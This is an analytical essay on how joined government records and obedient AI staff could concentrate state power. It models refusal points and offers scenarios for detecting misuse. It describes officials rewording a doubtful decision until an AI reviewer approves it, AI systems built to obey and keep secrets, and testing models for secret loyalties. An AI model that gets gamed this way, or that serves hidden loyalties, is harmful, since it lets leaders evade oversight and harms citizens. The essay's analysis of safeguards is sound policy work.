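In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) explains how such abuse could pass review. Today, a leader who wants to turn a regulator against opponents has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of them may leak. If the regulator uses a language model to check decisions, the leader's staff can revise a doubtful decision until the model approves it. If each new wording independently had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of fifty would pass. A human reviewer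 would become suspicious long before the fiftieth attempt.

In Peterson's model, clearer standards and better records at first reduce abuse because they expose blatant violations. Once these are rare, further standardisation can increase the danger, because a later government can learn from it exactly what counts as a violation. Peterson wants governments to keep audits but limit repeated attempts, and to judge each safeguard partly by how a hostile successor could use it, a test that also makes sense for databases.

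### When an agency can refuse

Integration could concentrate power within the state because it reduces the number of agencies that can refuse a request for data. Suppose a president wants files on some judges, and ten agencies each hold part of the records. If each agency refuses 20% of the time, independently of the others, the president gets complete files only about 11% of the time. If one keeper held all the records and was just as likely to refuse, the president would get them 80% of the time.

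Integration also makes the request easier to keep secret. If each of ten agencies independently has a 10% chance of leaking the request, asking all ten carries a 65% chance of a leak, compared with 10% for a single keeper of the combined data. This secrecy may matter more than the reduced chance of refusal. In the United States, replacing officials who refused took days, but the public learned what was happening from their departures.

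These figures overstate the protection, because agencies do not decide independently. A president who appoints all ten agency heads from the same circle will probably get the same answer from each, so ten agencies under one leader may protect people less than two under different leaders. Refusal protects people mainly when the agency holding the records answers to someone other than the leader who wants them, such as a court, a state government or an independent statistics office. In City Z, the tax office could withhold records from the mayor because its superiors were in the province or in Beijing.

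How well refusal protects people also depends on who has copies of a record. Keeping records separate helps when an official needs every keeper to agree, but not when one willing keeper is enough. If ten bodies can all supply the same record and each independently refuses 80% of the time, someone who asks them all will get it 89% of the time. Flock Safety, a US company, runs licence-plate cameras in over 6,000 cities for police, businesses and homeowners' associations. These customers own the data they collect, and Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws.

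Sania and colleagues find that centralised systems have fewer bodies that can veto a use, but that nobody can shut down a network like Flock's. Of the six systems they studied, officials had formally dismantled only one, a welfare fraud program in Amsterdam. The city government ran it alone, so it could end the program after audits found bias. A parliament may be able to close a central store just as easily, provided it still has the power to act and knows that the store exists.

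### Would loyal AI staff remove refusals anyway?

If AI systems replace the clerks, keeping data in separate agencies may protect people no better than a single database would. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, write that people sometimes resist a president because they have moral and political commitments, because the law protects them if they refuse illegal orders, and because a later government might prosecute them if they obey. AI systems have none of these reasons by default, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to build them to obey and to keep secrets. AI could also act too quickly for courts to intervene.

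Whether this is right depends on where the power to refuse lies. Suppose an order goes through only if both the agency that holds the data and the staff who must use it comply, and each does so 20% of the time. The order then succeeds 4% of the time. The effect of joining the records depends heavily on the staff:

| Staff who use the data | Records separate | Records joined |
|---|---|---|
| People who may refuse | 4% | 20% |
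| Loyal AI | 20% | 100% |

Joining the records adds 16 percentage points when the staff are people and 80 when they are loyal AI. If the agency can refuse to release its data, keeping records separate gives more protection when the staff are obedient AI, because fewer other obstacles remain. If the same loyal AI also decides whether to release the data, keeping the records separate adds no protection.

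In their Lawfare article, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress. Lawmakers could likewise require a tax agency's AI to refuse every request that tax law does not allow. The AI would have no job to lose, so it might refuse more consistently than a person. But an administration could replace the model even faster than it replaced the head of the Social Security Administration, and nobody would resign in protest. The safeguard, like human refusals, would therefore need protection from someone outside the president's control.

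Human refusal is also easy to overrate as a check on state power. Israel's military used an AI system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as targets. Sania and colleagues cite reports that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was male. The military said its analysts verified targets against international law. If the reports are right, replacing these analysts with AI would have removed very little restraint.

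Ordinary software can already join records, but AI that can do the work of staff may be some way off in most offices. The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. These totals do not show how many uses replaced an official who could have refused, which is the number that matters here.

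Loyal AI may benefit leaders less than they hope. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI in government to a royal secretariat that gradually takes control from the ruler by deciding what the ruler reads. Its example is Australia's Robodebt, an automated welfare-debt scheme that put the burden of proof on recipients. Ministers heard too little about the harm until it led to a royal commission. The scheme used simple arithmetic to compare benefit claims with tax records, so linked data and a crude program were enough to cause great harm that no leader intended.

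A leader who relies on one system to summarise every record cannot easily tell when the system is wrong. Separate agencies sometimes contradict one another, which can reveal errors. Joining their records may therefore move power away from the agencies without giving all of it to the leader. Some could go to whoever configures the software.

### Three scenarios

How much warning people would get, and which laws would help most, depends on how data and models combine. In the toy model, the scarcest of joined data (D), model capability (M) and enforcement capacity (E) limits control. In a softer version, data and models can make up for each other, so control is the smaller of their average and E. With E at 0.6, the two versions give these results:

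| Scenario | D | M | Control if the scarcest input limits it | Control if data and models substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI, separate records | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Joined records, weak AI | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| AI joins the records itself | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When a government has capable AI but separate records, joined records are the scarcest input. If the scarcest input limits control, new models won't increase the government's control, and data law matters more than limits on models. People also get a warning whenever the government tries to join its records. The signs are new sharing agreements, new legal exceptions and the removal of officials who object. The warning may be short, since the expanded SAVE took 58 days to launch and the government published its notices months afterwards.

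If models can substitute for data, the state's control is already almost as high as its number of officers allows, and no change in the law was there to signal this. Purchases from data brokers and contracts for analysis software would then be better signs of that control than data-sharing agreements, and restricting models would help limit it about as much as restricting data.

**Joined records, weak AI.** Denmark was roughly in this position for decades. M is low only for finding hidden opponents, since ordinary software is good enough for finding known people. Joining records can no longer serve as a warning, because the government has already done it. If the scarcest input limits control, installing a better model could triple the government's control within days.

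A jump in the number of searches would be one sign that software had begun to search the whole population's records. For India's NATGRID, which handles about 45,000 requests a month, that would mean a rise to several million. Limits on AI models should help most in this scenario, but governments can already download capable models. It may be more practical to limit how agencies analyze data, as Germany's constitutional court did for police, and to require them to delete old records.

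**AI joins the records itself.** This gives the least warning because, as in Mali, it requires no new law or public agreement. Outsiders might notice nothing, but auditors inside the government could look for bulk exports, new automated accounts, and single accounts that query several agencies.

Here data law works only if it stops agencies from releasing the data. If P, the share of records that agencies let one another use, is only 0.2, the result is the same as for capable AI with separate records. But a modest reform may achieve nothing. Cutting P from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves control at 0.6 because the officers still limit it. The law reduces control only when P falls below 0.6.

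This changes if AI takes over the officers' work too. With E at 0.9, control rises to 0.8, and any cut in P then reduces control. Automated enforcement would make data law more useful, provided the government still obeyed the law.

Few of these signs are tracked. To measure how much influence people are losing, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A useful counterpart for data would be the number of offices that must agree before one official can see a person's tax, health and police records together, and how often each office refused in the past year. A fall in the number of offices would be much easier to interpret than a fall in refusals, which could mean either that there were fewer improper requests or that officials are more afraid to refuse.

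### Does the focus on data distract from models and force?

Someone who worries mainly about coups could object that data law is irrelevant to that risk. A group with exclusive access to powerful AI and loyal autonomous weapons would not need administrative data to seize power, and once in power it could quickly repeal every privacy law. Legislators also have limited time, and working on data-sharing agreements leaves them less of it to address who commands military AI or who can use the strongest models.

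The objection is right about the seizure of power itself. Keeping records separate would not stop a coup by a group that controls enough force. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures aimed at the AI systems, such as testing them for secret loyalties and making sure no small group has sole access to the most capable ones. Those measures should come first if a coup is the main danger.

Elected leaders who erode a democracy usually have no such force and work mostly through lawful channels. Limits on the most advanced models would do little to stop them. Sania and colleagues found that the harm in their six cases did not depend on highly capable models. They recommend strict rules on sharing data between agencies and limits on how long agencies may keep it. The surveillance cases that Anthropic reported in 2026 also involved its older models.

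The risk of repeal is a serious weakness of data law, but some protections are harder to undo than others. A new government can lift a ban on sharing overnight, but if agencies never collected the information or have since deleted it, the government would have to collect it before searching it. That takes time and attracts attention, though the Dutch case shows that people may comply. Countries that fear a future government more than their present one should therefore care more about what agencies collect and keep than about who may currently see it.

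Control of force and control of data also matter at different stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Joined records can help a leader disable several of these by pressuring judges, removing voters from the rolls or finding the organisers of a strike. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the term "risk factor" for something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly treats the loss of privacy as something that might speed up power concentration.

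The right priority therefore depends on which account seems most likely. Control of weapons and access to models matter most for preventing a coup. Neither data law nor limits on a few models would address the main cause of gradual disempowerment, although an independent office for benefit payments would remove one way to exploit it. Caplan's argument suggests that the survival of freer rival states matters more than any database rule for preventing lasting totalitarianism. Data law should probably come first if the concern is erosion within a democracy, because a leader can begin joining records immediately with software the government already owns.
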